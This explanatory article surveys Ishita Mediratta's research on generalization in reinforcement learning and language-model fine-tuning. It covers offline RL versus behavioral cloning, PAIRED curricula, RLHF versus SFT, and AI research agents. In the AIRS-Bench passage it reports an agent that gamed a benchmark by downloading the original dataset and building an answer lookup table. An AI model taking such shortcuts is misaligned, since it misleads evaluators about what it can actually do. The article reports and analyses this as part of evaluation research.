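# Ishita Mediratta's research on generalization in reinforcement learning and language model fine-tuning

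## Who Ishita Mediratta is and what her papers ask

Ishita Mediratta is a machine learning researcher at Meta. Her co-authored papers from 2023 and 2024 deal with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and with fine-tuning, the further training that makes a raw language model useful as an assistant. Read together, the papers ask which training method helps a system perform well in situations unlike its training, and what drawbacks that method has. This shared question is an interpretation, since she and her co-authors never announced a joint program.

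### Basic terms

A cook who trains in an Italian restaurant will later get orders that never came up in training. Generalization is how well the cook handles them. Some of these orders will be ordinary, such as a pasta dish that was on the menu but that nobody ordered during training. Researchers call such cases in distribution (ID) because they come from the same source as the training data. Orders in a Thai restaurant, with different ingredients and diners, are out of distribution (OOD).

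The generalization gap is performance on familiar cases minus performance on new ones. Suppose diners give Anna 90 points out of 100 in the Italian restaurant and 70 in the Thai one, while Ben gets 55 and 50. Anna's gap is 20 points and Ben's is only 5, but Anna's food is better in both places. A cook whose food is equally bad in both restaurants has a gap of zero. Because a high test score and a small gap are different things, two people can disagree about which method "generalizes better" when one is looking at the score and the other at the gap.

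The cook can learn in several ways. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the cook prepares dishes, sees how diners react and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the cook has only a fixed log of what earlier cooks did and how diners rated it, and must work out from it what would please diners most. The log covers only some dishes and techniques, so the cook may overrate an untried combination and get no feedback from diners to correct the mistake. In behavioral cloning (BC), the cook copies the actions in the log and ignores the ratings. One would expect the ratings to help, especially when some of the earlier cooks were mediocre, because a cook who only copies also picks up their mistakes.

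Language models are fine-tuned with close counterparts of these methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioral cloning with text, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Good examples are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which scores individual answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then fine-tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

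Best-of-N sampling (BoN) uses the same reward model but doesn't retrain the language model. The language model drafts N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used N = 16. Developers rarely use the method in practice because generating 16 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation.

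A cook who trains only to please one taster may drift into tricks, such as sugar in everything. The KL penalty guards against this by charging the model for moving away from the SFT model it started from. Kirk and colleagues trained their summarization model on the reward

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL( π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and RM(x, y) the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities for possible answers have moved from the SFT model's. β, which they set at 0.05, determines how heavily that movement is penalized.

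Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ. Per-input diversity is the variation among answers to the same prompt, such as sixteen responses to one question. Across-input diversity is the variation among answers to different prompts, and it is low if those answers all have the same style, for example. A lack of variety is one of the drawbacks in the opening question. It hardly matters to someone who wants one good summary, but it does matter to someone who wants twenty different story ideas.

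### Career and part in the papers

According to Mediratta's web page, she studied computer science at BITS Pilani and wrote an undergraduate thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on 3D computer vision and on connecting language to visual scenes. In September 2021 she became an AI resident, a one-year research trainee, at the London office of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. There she worked with Roberta Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel on "systematic generalization" in reinforcement learning, which means getting agents to cope with the full range of variations an environment can take. Meta AI (2022) wrote in a profile of that year's residents that she was developing automatic curricula for agents and testing them in environments generated by a program.

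She later moved to FAIR in New York, where, according to her undated page, she is building foundation models (large general-purpose models) for multimodal data. The most recent sources for her position are papers from 2026, one listing her at FAIR and another at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Both can be correct, since Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* describes a reorganization in which FAIR is one part of the company's larger AI group. Her page lists research papers but no essay or statement on AI risk. The papers' conclusions are joint work with her coauthors and don't show her personal views on AI risk.

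Her role varies considerably from paper to paper. She is first author of *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, in which Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) repaired a method where one agent designs training levels for others. She shares first authorship of *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* with Qingfei You. In that paper, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) compared online RL with methods that learn from recorded data, and found that behavioral cloning generally performed better in new environments than offline RL.

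She is second of seven authors on the RLHF paper, which lists each author's contributions. Robert Kirk led the project, set its direction, designed and ran most of the experiments and wrote much of the text. Mediratta "assisted with programming and running the RLHF training experiments" and, like all the authors, helped discuss experiment design and edit the paper. The project, which mainly found that RLHF did better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs but gave less varied answers, was therefore more Kirk's than hers.

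### The agenda behind the papers

These papers came out of a collaboration between Meta and University College London (UCL), where several co-authors belonged to a group called UCL DARK. The papers list Mediratta only at Meta. The offline RL paper lists Minqi Jiang and Raileanu at both institutions, the environment-design paper lists Rocktäschel at UCL, and the RLHF paper lists Kirk and Edward Grefenstette at UCL.

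Much of the shared agenda is a reaction to the habit in reinforcement learning of training and testing an agent in the same environment. An agent that has played one level of a game a million times may have learned only that level, not how to play the game in general. To find out, researchers use procedurally generated environments, in which a program builds each level from a seed. They train the agent on some levels and test it on levels it has never seen.

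The formal model is the contextual Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and rewards. In the contextual version, some of these depend on a variable c, the context, which the agent never observes directly. In a video game, c is the level, which determines where the agent starts and how its surroundings behave. In a simulated shop, c is the customer's request, which determines what counts as success. For the game experiments, Mediratta and colleagues used 200 levels for training, 50 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test.

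The agenda also covers how to choose the training levels. Random levels are often too easy or impossible, and designing good ones by hand is a great deal of work. An automatic curriculum hands the job to an algorithm that keeps adjusting the levels to what the agent can currently do. In the version that the environment-design paper set out to improve, called PAIRED, a "teacher" agent builds a level and two "student" agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, both play it. The teacher's reward is the regret:

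regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

where the return is the total reward a student collects. An impossible level earns the teacher nothing, because both students fail, and neither does a trivial one, because both succeed. The teacher profits only from levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot yet, so as the protagonist improves the levels have to become harder. If the three agents reach an equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing its behavior alone, the protagonist provably follows a policy that keeps its worst-case regret as small as possible. That guarantee is theoretical. In practice the teacher is hard to train, and rival methods dispense with it: they generate levels at random, keep the ones with high estimated regret and in some cases mutate them.

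The game experiments and the language model experiments use "new" in different senses. In the games, the training and test levels come from the same generator, so the test levels are unseen but of a familiar kind. Kirk and colleagues tested a larger change, from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles, and measured the gap between two test sets, neither of which the model had trained on. A ten-point gap in one paper is therefore not comparable with a ten-point gap in the other.

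### The continuation in 2026

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, March 2026), on which Mediratta is tenth of 25 authors, examines the generalization gap in another kind of system, the AI research agent. This is a language model that writes machine learning code, runs it and tries to improve on the result. The team ran their agent on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Such an agent produces many candidate solutions, uses a validation score to decide which to develop further, and submits one, which is then tested on data the agent could not see. In earlier systems, the validation score kept rising during long runs while the test score stalled or fell. Researchers had thought this was overfitting, with the agent fitting its solutions to quirks of the validation data.

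Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected the scoring instead. Earlier agents split the data again for each candidate solution and reported their own scores, so a mediocre solution could win through a lucky split or a bug. In one case, an agent's code compared text labels with numerical ones, and the scoring function returned a perfect error of 0.0 whatever the predictions were, so a search using that score would keep ranking that solution first.

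Their remedy, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, sets the data splits once, before the search begins. The agent trains on 80 percent of the labeled data. A separate program scores every candidate on another 10 percent, whose labels the agent never sees, and that score guides the search. The last 10 percent is used only to pick the final submission.

The measure of success was percentile rank, the position the agent would have reached among the human competitors. The paper reports that the protocol raised this rank by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but its table of results implies somewhat larger gains of 15.0 and 19.7. In the table, the agent ranked at 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 with the protocol, compared with 56.8 and 56.3 without it. Each of these figures has a standard error of about four points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but there is little doubt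 that the protocol helped.

The authors concluded that evaluation noise, not memorization, had caused the earlier decline. If the agent had been overfitting to the data that guided its search, picking the final solution by its score on those data should have given worse and worse test results as the search went on. Test results kept improving, and picking by the untouched 10 percent made little difference. The same comparison suggests that most of the benefit came from fixed splits and outside scoring, and little from reserving separate data for the final choice. A gap of about four points remained between the solutions the agent picked and the best it had found. The authors expect that true overfitting may yet appear as agents get more computing power.

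Hidden labels do not stop every shortcut. The same team ran the agent on 20 tasks from recent machine learning research, collected in *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), which Mediratta also co-authored. The agent beat the best published result on 11 tasks, but only 6 of those results held up when the team audited the code by hand. On a set of financial questions, the agent had got a perfect score by downloading the original dataset from the internet and building a lookup table of the answers. Even so, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, adopted the evaluation protocol in August for another research agent without testing the protocol again. Mediratta is not an author of that paper, but it too comes largely from FAIR.

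She is also fourth of seven authors on *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026), which studies how sharply a model's loss (its error on the training objective) curves as its parameters change. The paper's measure is 2/η, where η is the smallest step along the current training direction that increases the loss. It takes only five or six evaluations of the model, so it is practical for models with billions of parameters. The researchers used a variant to study how far fine-tuning on mathematics moves a model from the region of parameters where its original training left it. Mixing in more of the original data kept the model closer. Models that left the region scored better on grade-school mathematics problems but worse on a broad test of general reasoning than models that stayed.

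## Whether agents trained on recorded data cope with new environments

Offline RL learns from the recorded rewards, so it should have an advantage over behavioral cloning (BC) whenever the demonstrations are imperfect. Researchers disagree about whether it keeps that advantage in new environments.

### The case for learning from rewards

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, made a detailed case for offline RL. They derived upper limits on how far each method can fall short of the best possible behavior. Without the logarithmic factors, the limits are:

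BC: shortfall ≲ (C\* − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N

Offline RL: shortfall ≲ √(C\* · S · H/N) + C\* · S · H/N

N is the number of recorded steps, S is the number of possible situations, and H is roughly the number of steps over which the agent's choices matter. C\* measures how poorly the data cover what an ideal agent would do. It equals 1 if an ideal agent produced the data and rises as coverage gets worse. Adding data shrinks every term except (C\* − 1) · H/2. An agent that copies mediocre demonstrations therefore stays mediocre no matter how many it gets, while offline RL can keep improving.

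This also makes intuitive sense. A robot can reach toward a cup in many ways, and only the grasp has to be exact. Offline RL can learn from rewards that most approaches work equally well, whereas BC tries to reproduce whatever the demonstrator did. Offline RL can also combine the good parts of different failed attempts. Even mistakes in the data can be useful, because they show what happens off the ideal path and how to get back to it.

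The experiments supported this, sometimes by a wide margin. In a simulated robot task called open-grasp, BC succeeded 33 percent of the time after training on expert demonstrations. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline RL method, succeeded 92 percent of the time after training on the same amount of noisier data. In a task twice as long, BC succeeded 14.5 percent of the time and CQL 86 percent.

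When both methods learned from expert data, however, standard CQL usually did no better than BC, and it outperformed BC on most tasks only after tuning. In a maze where the data included varied starting positions, BC succeeded 55 percent of the time, untuned CQL 19 percent and tuned CQL 67 percent. Kumar and colleagues concluded that offline RL can be the better choice when starting conditions change between data collection and use.

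That claim is narrow, because the starting positions varied but the maze was always the same. Also, in their analysis, BC acts at random in any situation missing from the data, and offline RL can do no better without further assumptions. A new game level consists almost entirely of such situations. Performance there depends on how a neural network extends what it has learned to situations that only look similar, which the formulas don't account for.

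### The test on new levels

In the offline RL paper, Mediratta and colleagues argued that researchers had mostly demonstrated offline RL's advantage by training and testing in the same environment. To test offline RL in new environments, they used 16 games from Procgen, a collection of simple two-dimensional video games with generated levels. For each game, they trained an agent on the 200 training levels with PPO, a widely used online RL algorithm, and recorded a million steps of its play as expert data. A second, mixed dataset drew half its steps from that agent and half from an earlier version that scored half as well.

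They compared BC with five other methods. Three were offline RL methods, which estimate an action's value, the total reward expected to follow it. To avoid overestimating the value of unrecorded actions, BCQ considers only actions that are likely in the data, CQL lowers value estimates, and IQL estimates the value of the best action without evaluating unrecorded ones. The other two were transformers, the type of network behind language models. The BC transformer copies actions based on the episode so far, and the Decision Transformer also takes a target total reward as input.

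BC had the best average score on unseen levels with both datasets. It ranked first in 12 of the 16 games with expert data and in 9 with mixed data. The table gives some of the test scores, which can be compared within a game but not between games.

| Game | BC, expert data | Best offline RL method, expert data | BC, mixed data | Best offline RL method, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 7.85 | 2.21 | 6.56 | 0.80 |
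| Climber | 4.91 | 2.33 | 4.64 | 0.94 |
| Maze | 4.46 | 3.04 | 4.77 | 2.10 |
| Leaper | 2.84 | 2.82 | 2.60 | 2.43 |
| Bossfight | 5.87 | 8.13 | 5.13 | 7.91 |
| Starpilot | 17.69 | 22.88 | 17.93 | 21.86 |

BC generalizes better than offline RL on average, but some of its wins, as in Leaper, are too small to mean much. In four of the 16 games (Bigfish, Bossfight, Fruitbot and Starpilot), at least one of the three offline RL methods clearly beat BC with both datasets. In the other 12 games, none beat BC with either dataset. Offline RL's wins are probably not chance, since they occurred in the same games with both datasets.

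The team also checked that their versions of the offline RL methods worked. They trained and tested agents on the same level, using 100,000 recorded steps. With mixed data, offline RL matched or beat BC on most games, as earlier research would predict. The result was weaker on a second level, where offline RL matched or beat BC in 9 of 16 games. Broken code is therefore unlikely to explain the poor scores on new levels.

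WebShop, the other half of the benchmark, simulates an online store with more than a million real products. The agent receives an instruction, such as to find a blue electric foot grinder for under 50 dollars, and has to choose, customize and buy an item. The agents learned from human demonstrations of 398 instructions and were tested on 500 others. Only BC, BCQ and CQL were included, because the other methods would have needed substantial changes. On the test instructions, BC had the highest average score and the highest success rate, which is the share of purchases that earned the full reward. On the training instructions, BCQ had a slightly higher success rate than BC, apparently because it bought only when it was confident.

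BC has the further advantage of not needing rewards. The team could recover rewards for only 452 of the 1,571 human demonstrations in the original dataset, so BC could have learned from many demonstrations that offline RL could not use.

### Where BC's lead comes from

With mixed data, BC's lead over value-estimation methods on new levels seems to come from its higher training scores rather than from better generalization. All the methods had a similar generalization gap on average. In Climber, BC scored 6.94 on the training levels and 4.64 on the test levels, while CQL scored 2.98 and 0.94. Both lost a little over two points, so BC's lead of about four points on the training levels was only slightly smaller on the test levels.

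The variety of the training data seems to hurt offline RL here more than the novelty of the test levels does. Offline RL does well when trained on data from one level but poorly when trained on data from 200, even when tested on those same 200. Mediratta and colleagues acknowledge that methods in such settings typically underfit, meaning that they fail to learn the training levels properly.

BC generalized better than the Decision Transformer when both were trained on expert data from Miner. The Decision Transformer scored 11.42 on the training levels, almost as much as BC's 12.36, but on new levels it fell to 1.47, while BC fell only to 7.85.

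The authors suggest that offline RL is too risk-averse. It avoids actions it has not seen in its training data, which leaves it with poor options in an unfamiliar environment. Behavioral cloning (BC) doesn't have this restriction and repeats whatever worked in the most similar situation in its data. This may well be part of the explanation, but it doesn't obviously explain why offline RL was already behind on familiar levels.

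Inadequate tuning could instead explain offline RL's weak results. Mediratta and colleagues tried several settings for each method but chose one setting for all 16 games. The settings they list don't include the extra regularization (changes that control how closely a network fits its data) that Kumar and colleagues used to rescue CQL. Given how much that tuning helped in the maze, better-tuned offline RL might have narrowed the gap in Procgen. The single-level results don't rule this out, because a setting that works well enough for one level may not for 200.

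### Whether the comparison with online RL is fair

Every offline method, including BC, did worse on average than PPO on unseen levels. This is useful to know in practice, but it is not a fair comparison of ways of learning. PPO had 25 million steps of experience in each game, while the offline methods mostly had one million. PPO also produced the demonstrations that BC imitated, so BC was unlikely to outperform it.

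The expert data contain only the play of the finished agent, whereas PPO also learned from its poor early attempts, its gradual improvement, and the consequences of its mistakes. Mediratta and colleagues think this wider range of experience explains online RL's advantage.

Raising the expert data to 10 million steps improved the offline methods only slightly, so the amount of data alone probably doesn't account for PPO's lead. The team also trained these methods on up to 10 million steps sampled from PPO's whole training run, including its mistakes. All of them did very badly, even on the training levels, which suggests that a mixture of good and bad play isn't enough. But the team didn't train any offline method on the full 25 million steps, so the paper doesn't show how they would compare with PPO given equal experience.

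### More levels or more data

For anyone collecting data, the most useful finding is that adding more levels improved generalization more than adding more data from the same levels. Mediratta and colleagues kept the expert data at one million steps and spread it over more levels, from 200 up to 100,000. Scores on the training levels hardly changed, while scores on new levels rose substantially for every method. When the researchers instead kept the 200 levels and increased the data from one million to 10 million steps, both scores rose slightly and the gap between them stayed about the same.

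The team trained a new PPO agent for each number of levels, so the demonstrator changed along with the variety of the recorded scenes. An agent that has practiced on 100,000 levels has probably learned more general habits than one that has practiced on 200, and agents trained on its recordings would learn those habits too. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a better demonstrator rather than more varied scenes. Recording one demonstrator on different numbers of levels would separate the two effects.

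A million steps spread over 100,000 levels is ten steps per level, and a typical episode is longer than that, so the dataset probably includes only a fraction of the levels. This doesn't undermine the result, but it means the benefit came from far fewer than 100,000 levels.

In WebShop, the team could not separate variety from quantity because every additional demonstration came with a new instruction. Performance rose sharply up to 500 demonstrations and changed little between 500 and 10,000. More variety evidently stops helping at some point, at least when one imperfect model produces all the demonstrations, as in that experiment.

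### Copying while still learning from rewards

The environment-design paper tested copying in agents that were also learning online. It used PAIRED, which trains two students, a protagonist and an antagonist, and rewards a teacher for designing levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. The teacher often settled on a narrow range of designs, and one student could fall too far behind to catch up. In a car racing game, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks after five million steps, although the antagonist had mastered them.

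Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, an entropy bonus, rewards the teacher and the students for varying their choices. The second, copying, adds a penalty to the protagonist's training objective for acting differently from the antagonist, using the same KL measure as RLHF. In the two-way version, the antagonist also copies the protagonist.

The table shows the average share of 12 unseen mazes that the protagonist solved after training in mazes with either 25 wall blocks or 0 to 60. The last column is the average score on 20 racing tracks modeled on Formula 1 circuits. Robust PLR and ACCEL are two of the rival methods that work without a trained teacher.

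| Method | 25-block mazes | 0–60-block mazes | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| One-way copying | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| Two-way copying | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way copying | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way copying | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Best rival | 0.64 (Robust PLR) | 0.61 (ACCEL) | 531 (Robust PLR) |

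The entropy bonus helped everywhere. Adding one-way copying to it improved results in the 25-block mazes and worsened them in racing, while adding two-way copying did the opposite. The authors suggest that both students were already doing equally well in the sparse mazes, so the antagonist had nothing to gain from imitating the protagonist. In the 0–60-block mazes, PAIRED did best with the bonus alone, but its lead over the versions that add copying is well within the margin of error.

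Unlike an offline learner, these students still receive rewards, and the partner they copy is still improving. The results therefore can't show whether BC beats offline RL on recorded data, but they are evidence against any general rule that imitation either improves or reduces an agent's adaptability.

### Follow-up work

Two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology from June 2024 retested the main claims on a small scale. Both used a grid world of four rooms, with 40 starting situations for training and 40 new ones for each test. Museur (2024), in *Closing the Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning with WSAC-N*, built an offline RL method that uses several value estimates and rates actions lower when the estimates disagree. It did worse than BC on new tasks with expert data and with every kind of imperfect data. Enlarging the dataset three or nine times without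 adding variety made almost no difference. Museur tuned the methods without running them in the environment, whereas Mediratta and colleagues had used trial runs on the validation levels, which someone with only recorded data could not do.

Geist (2024), in *Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined RL with BC. Soft actor-critic, an RL method designed for online use, mostly failed when it had only recorded data. With an added term that rewards copying the recorded actions, it did nearly as well as BC on new tasks. After learning from perfect demonstrations, BC itself earned the full reward of 1.0 on the training tasks but only 0.2 to 0.3 on new ones. These student projects used little computing power and one toy environment, so they add only modest evidence, but with different algorithms and a different game they reached the same conclusions as the Procgen experiments.

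In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), two of whom supervised both theses, later questioned the idea that caution limits offline RL. Offline RL methods use pessimism, which means deliberately underestimating values to keep the agent away from untested actions. They argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether it is applied evenly. Suppose a task stays the same however it is rotated. An agent that underrates its options equally in every orientation still ranks them correctly. But if its data cover some orientations better than others, it may underrate good actions in one orientation and not in another, and so learn a distinction that doesn't exist.

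They proved a version of this for very wide neural networks. If the pessimism respects the symmetry of the task and leaves a large enough margin between good and bad actions, the agent can, with high probability, act optimally in new contexts, no matter how pessimistic it is. They also proved that in some cases a mildly pessimistic agent that violates the symmetry does worse than an extremely pessimistic one that respects it.

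Their test case was a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its hand to the center of a circle. The arm's base was at one of four points on the circle during training and could be anywhere on it in the test. As the pessimism grew a thousandfold, the test score rose from 0.76 to 0.99 with symmetrical pessimism and fell to 0.23 with asymmetrical pessimism.

In a second experiment, the agents learned their values from recorded data, which came from only one of the four positions. IQL trained on mixed-quality data scored 0.34 in the test. Adding rotated copies of the data raised the score to 0.68, and penalizing the network for giving different outputs for a scene and its rotated copy raised it to 0.96. Weltevrede and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues that likewise found that pessimism can help generalization when the agent can't observe which environment it is in.

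This challenges the risk-aversion explanation and fits the finding about variety, since data from more levels should make coverage more even. But it is far from enough to show that offline RL copes well with new environments. The arm is a single simple task with a symmetry that the researchers knew in advance, and nobody has a comparably clear list of symmetries for Miner or an online store. The main experiments compare versions of offline RL with one another, not with BC. The theory also assumes that the agent already acts perfectly in its training contexts, but in Procgen offline RL fell short even on the training levels.

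## Whether RLHF generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning

In Procgen, agents that copied recorded play did better on new levels than agents that learned from the recorded rewards. The order seems to reverse with language models, where Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF gave better answers to unfamiliar inputs than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to copy example answers. The two results are compatible because in RLHF the model keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them. That makes RLHF more like online RL, which also beat copying in Procgen. Researchers disagree about how much of RLHF's lead comes from better generalization and whether better SFT could remove it.

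### The training pipeline

For the summarization task, Kirk and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. In the SFT stage, they trained it to imitate the summaries attached to about 120,000 Reddit posts. They trained a second copy of LLaMA as the reward model, using about 64,000 pairs of summaries that human annotators had compared.

The RL stage started with a copy of the SFT model and trained it with PPO, the online algorithm from the game experiments. In each of 750 rounds, the model generated 256 summaries, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The KL penalty, with β at 0.05, kept the model close to its starting point. Larger values of β, up to 1.0, generally made the summaries worse. This stage needs posts but no human-written summaries, since the model generates them itself.

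For the second task, following instructions, the team used already trained models from AlpacaFarm, an open research framework that also builds on LLaMA 7B. The SFT examples came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Human annotators compared answers from the SFT model, and the reward model was trained on those comparisons.

RLHF adds a reward model and RL training to SFT. Best-of-16 sampling separates their effects by using the reward model without RL, so any gain over SFT comes from choosing well among answers the SFT model could already write.

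### Results on unfamiliar inputs

GPT-4 received an input, a model's answer and a reference answer, and chose the better answer. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it won. The new inputs came from news articles, AlpacaEval (a collection of public instruction datasets), and "sequential instructions", which contain several steps. One such instruction is to sort five emotions into two categories and explain each choice.

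| Training inputs | New inputs | Order of scores on new inputs | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | Sequential instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

SFT came last on every test, including those with familiar inputs. In the instruction tests it was at a disadvantage because text-davinci-003 wrote both its training examples and the reference answers. A model that imitated text-davinci-003 perfectly would win only half the comparisons, while RLHF has no such limit. The gap between a method's scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs corrects for RLHF's advantage on familiar ones, and on that measure RLHF clearly won only on the hardest shift. Kirk and colleagues suggest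 that this may be why RLHF models do well as chatbots, whose users often ask for things far from the training data.

When GPT-4 chose directly between RLHF and SFT answers, RLHF's win rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, an advantage that was not visible in the gap. The authors still described the overall evidence as mixed, with RLHF generalizing about as well as SFT or slightly worse on the milder shifts.

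In best-of-16, the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model chooses one. If both models had become worse on news articles, the best-of-16 score should have fallen more than SFT's, and it fell by the same amount. The reward model agreed with human preferences on 75.8 percent of the Reddit pairs and 71.6 percent of the news pairs. But people also agree with one another less often about news summaries, about 66 percent of the time compared with 70 percent for Reddit, so the reward model may be no worse on news. The drop therefore seems to come from the SFT model, which gives the reward model weaker summaries to choose from.

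Best-of-16 also beat RLHF at summarization, on both familiar and new inputs. In that task, RL training looks like a way to get part of the benefit of a good reward model with less compute at inference. RLHF's lead over best-of-16 at instruction following suggests that RL itself can add some benefit, but the team did not investigate why the ranking differed between the two tasks, which used somewhat different training procedures.

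### Weak points in the evidence

The most serious doubt is whether GPT-4, the judge, favors long answers. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, but they report no correction of the win rates for length. If GPT-4 does favor long answers, RLHF gets an undeserved advantage, perhaps most of all on instructions with several parts, where there is more to say. For summarization, they at least told GPT-4 in the prompt that a good summary is concise. For instructions, they relied on earlier evidence that GPT-4's judgments agree with people's.

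The team checked GPT-4's judgments of summaries against people's, and GPT-4 matched earlier human choices about as often as people match one another. It also had people compare SFT and RLHF summaries with the references for 25 inputs from each test set, with two labelers per comparison. On news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24 percent of the time and the SFT summary 8 percent of the time. The human labelers preferred each to the reference 30 percent of the time. With 25 inputs, chance could move either human figure by ten points or more, so the human result neither refutes nor supports RLHF's lead on news.

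To address the concern about relying on a single small model, the paper includes experiments with OPT language models in five sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The team trained them on short Reddit posts and tested them on long ones, then repeated this from negative posts to positive ones and from one forum to the rest of Reddit. At the largest size, best-of-16 again beat RLHF, and RLHF beat SFT, both on posts like those in training and on the new kinds. The scores came from a separate reward model trained on the full set of the same human comparisons. That model is likely to give higher scores to methods that optimize for a similar reward model, so the OPT results are weaker support than they appear. The largest OPT model tested is also tiny by current standards, and the authors acknowledge that other models and tasks might behave differently.

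### The case that RL generalizes better

Kirk and colleagues did not test why RLHF might generalize better, but they mention two ideas from other researchers. One is that RL trains a model in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. The other is that SFT trains a model to state things even when they conflict with what it has already learned, whereas RLHF lets it find a good answer among the things it would say anyway. Both ideas rest on a difference in the training objectives, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write as follows:

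SFT: loss = −E[ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from the example answers

RL: loss = −E[ A(x, y) · log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from the model itself

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. A is the advantage, which is positive if y scored better than the model's other answers to the same prompt and negative if it scored worse. RL uses these scores to change the probabilities of answers the model generated itself, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate answers from another source.

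The best-known evidence for RL comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images, first with SFT and then with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through city streets, answering with compass directions in training and with "left" or "right" in the test. Two further tests changed only the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

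| Test | Starting model (%) | After RL (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new rule, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, new rule, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, new rule, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, new rule, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards, new color | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

More SFT made the model worse in every test, and RL made it better, but the size of the difference should be interpreted carefully. SFT's fall from 80.8 to 1.3 seems to reflect a fixed habit more than a lost sense of direction, since a model that keeps answering "north" gets almost nothing right when the valid answers are "left" and "right". RL's gains on the new card rule were small, and the model was still wrong about 85 percent of the time.

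RL also needed favorable conditions. A program checked each answer and let the model try again. With ten checks, RL raised the score on the new card rule by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points with one check. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every RL run failed because the model produced rambling text instead of answers the program could check. After too much initial SFT, RL could not restore performance on the new rule.

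Shenfeld and colleagues instead studied how much a model forgets while it learns something new. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The RL reward was success or failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared SFT and RL models that performed equally well on the new task. The RL models kept nearly all their old skills, while the SFT models lost a good deal, most of all when learning mathematics.

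The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. It explained 71 percent of the variation in the language model experiments and 96 percent in a toy experiment with a small network. In the toy task, the network had to identify a handwritten digit as even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity, so many different ways of answering were perfect. RL tended to settle on one close to the network's original behavior, because it could only reinforce answers the network was already giving. SFT trained the network toward the answers in the example labels, however far they were from its original behavior.

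The researchers then identified the correct labels that would change the network least. After SFT on those labels, the network forgot even less than it did after RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. These results are strong evidence that, at least for forgetting, the answers a model learns from matter more than the algorithm. They explain RL's advantage over ordinary SFT and suggest how SFT could match RL.

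### The case for better SFT

*RL's Razor* changed the labels, while other researchers have changed the prompts or the loss. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that fixed prompts cause much of SFT's apparent failure to generalize. If every training example has the same instructions, the model can ignore them and learn one way of responding, which it keeps using when the instructions change. This fits the collapse in the navigation task. Varying the instructions during training removed this shortcut, and the model followed new versions without getting worse at the old ones.

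Varied prompts help with new rules, but worked reasoning in the example answers is what helped with harder problems. Models trained on such answers did better on larger grids in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on arithmetic with five cards. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the RL models in the comparison. This result directly challenges Chu and colleagues, although it covers only a few kinds of puzzle.

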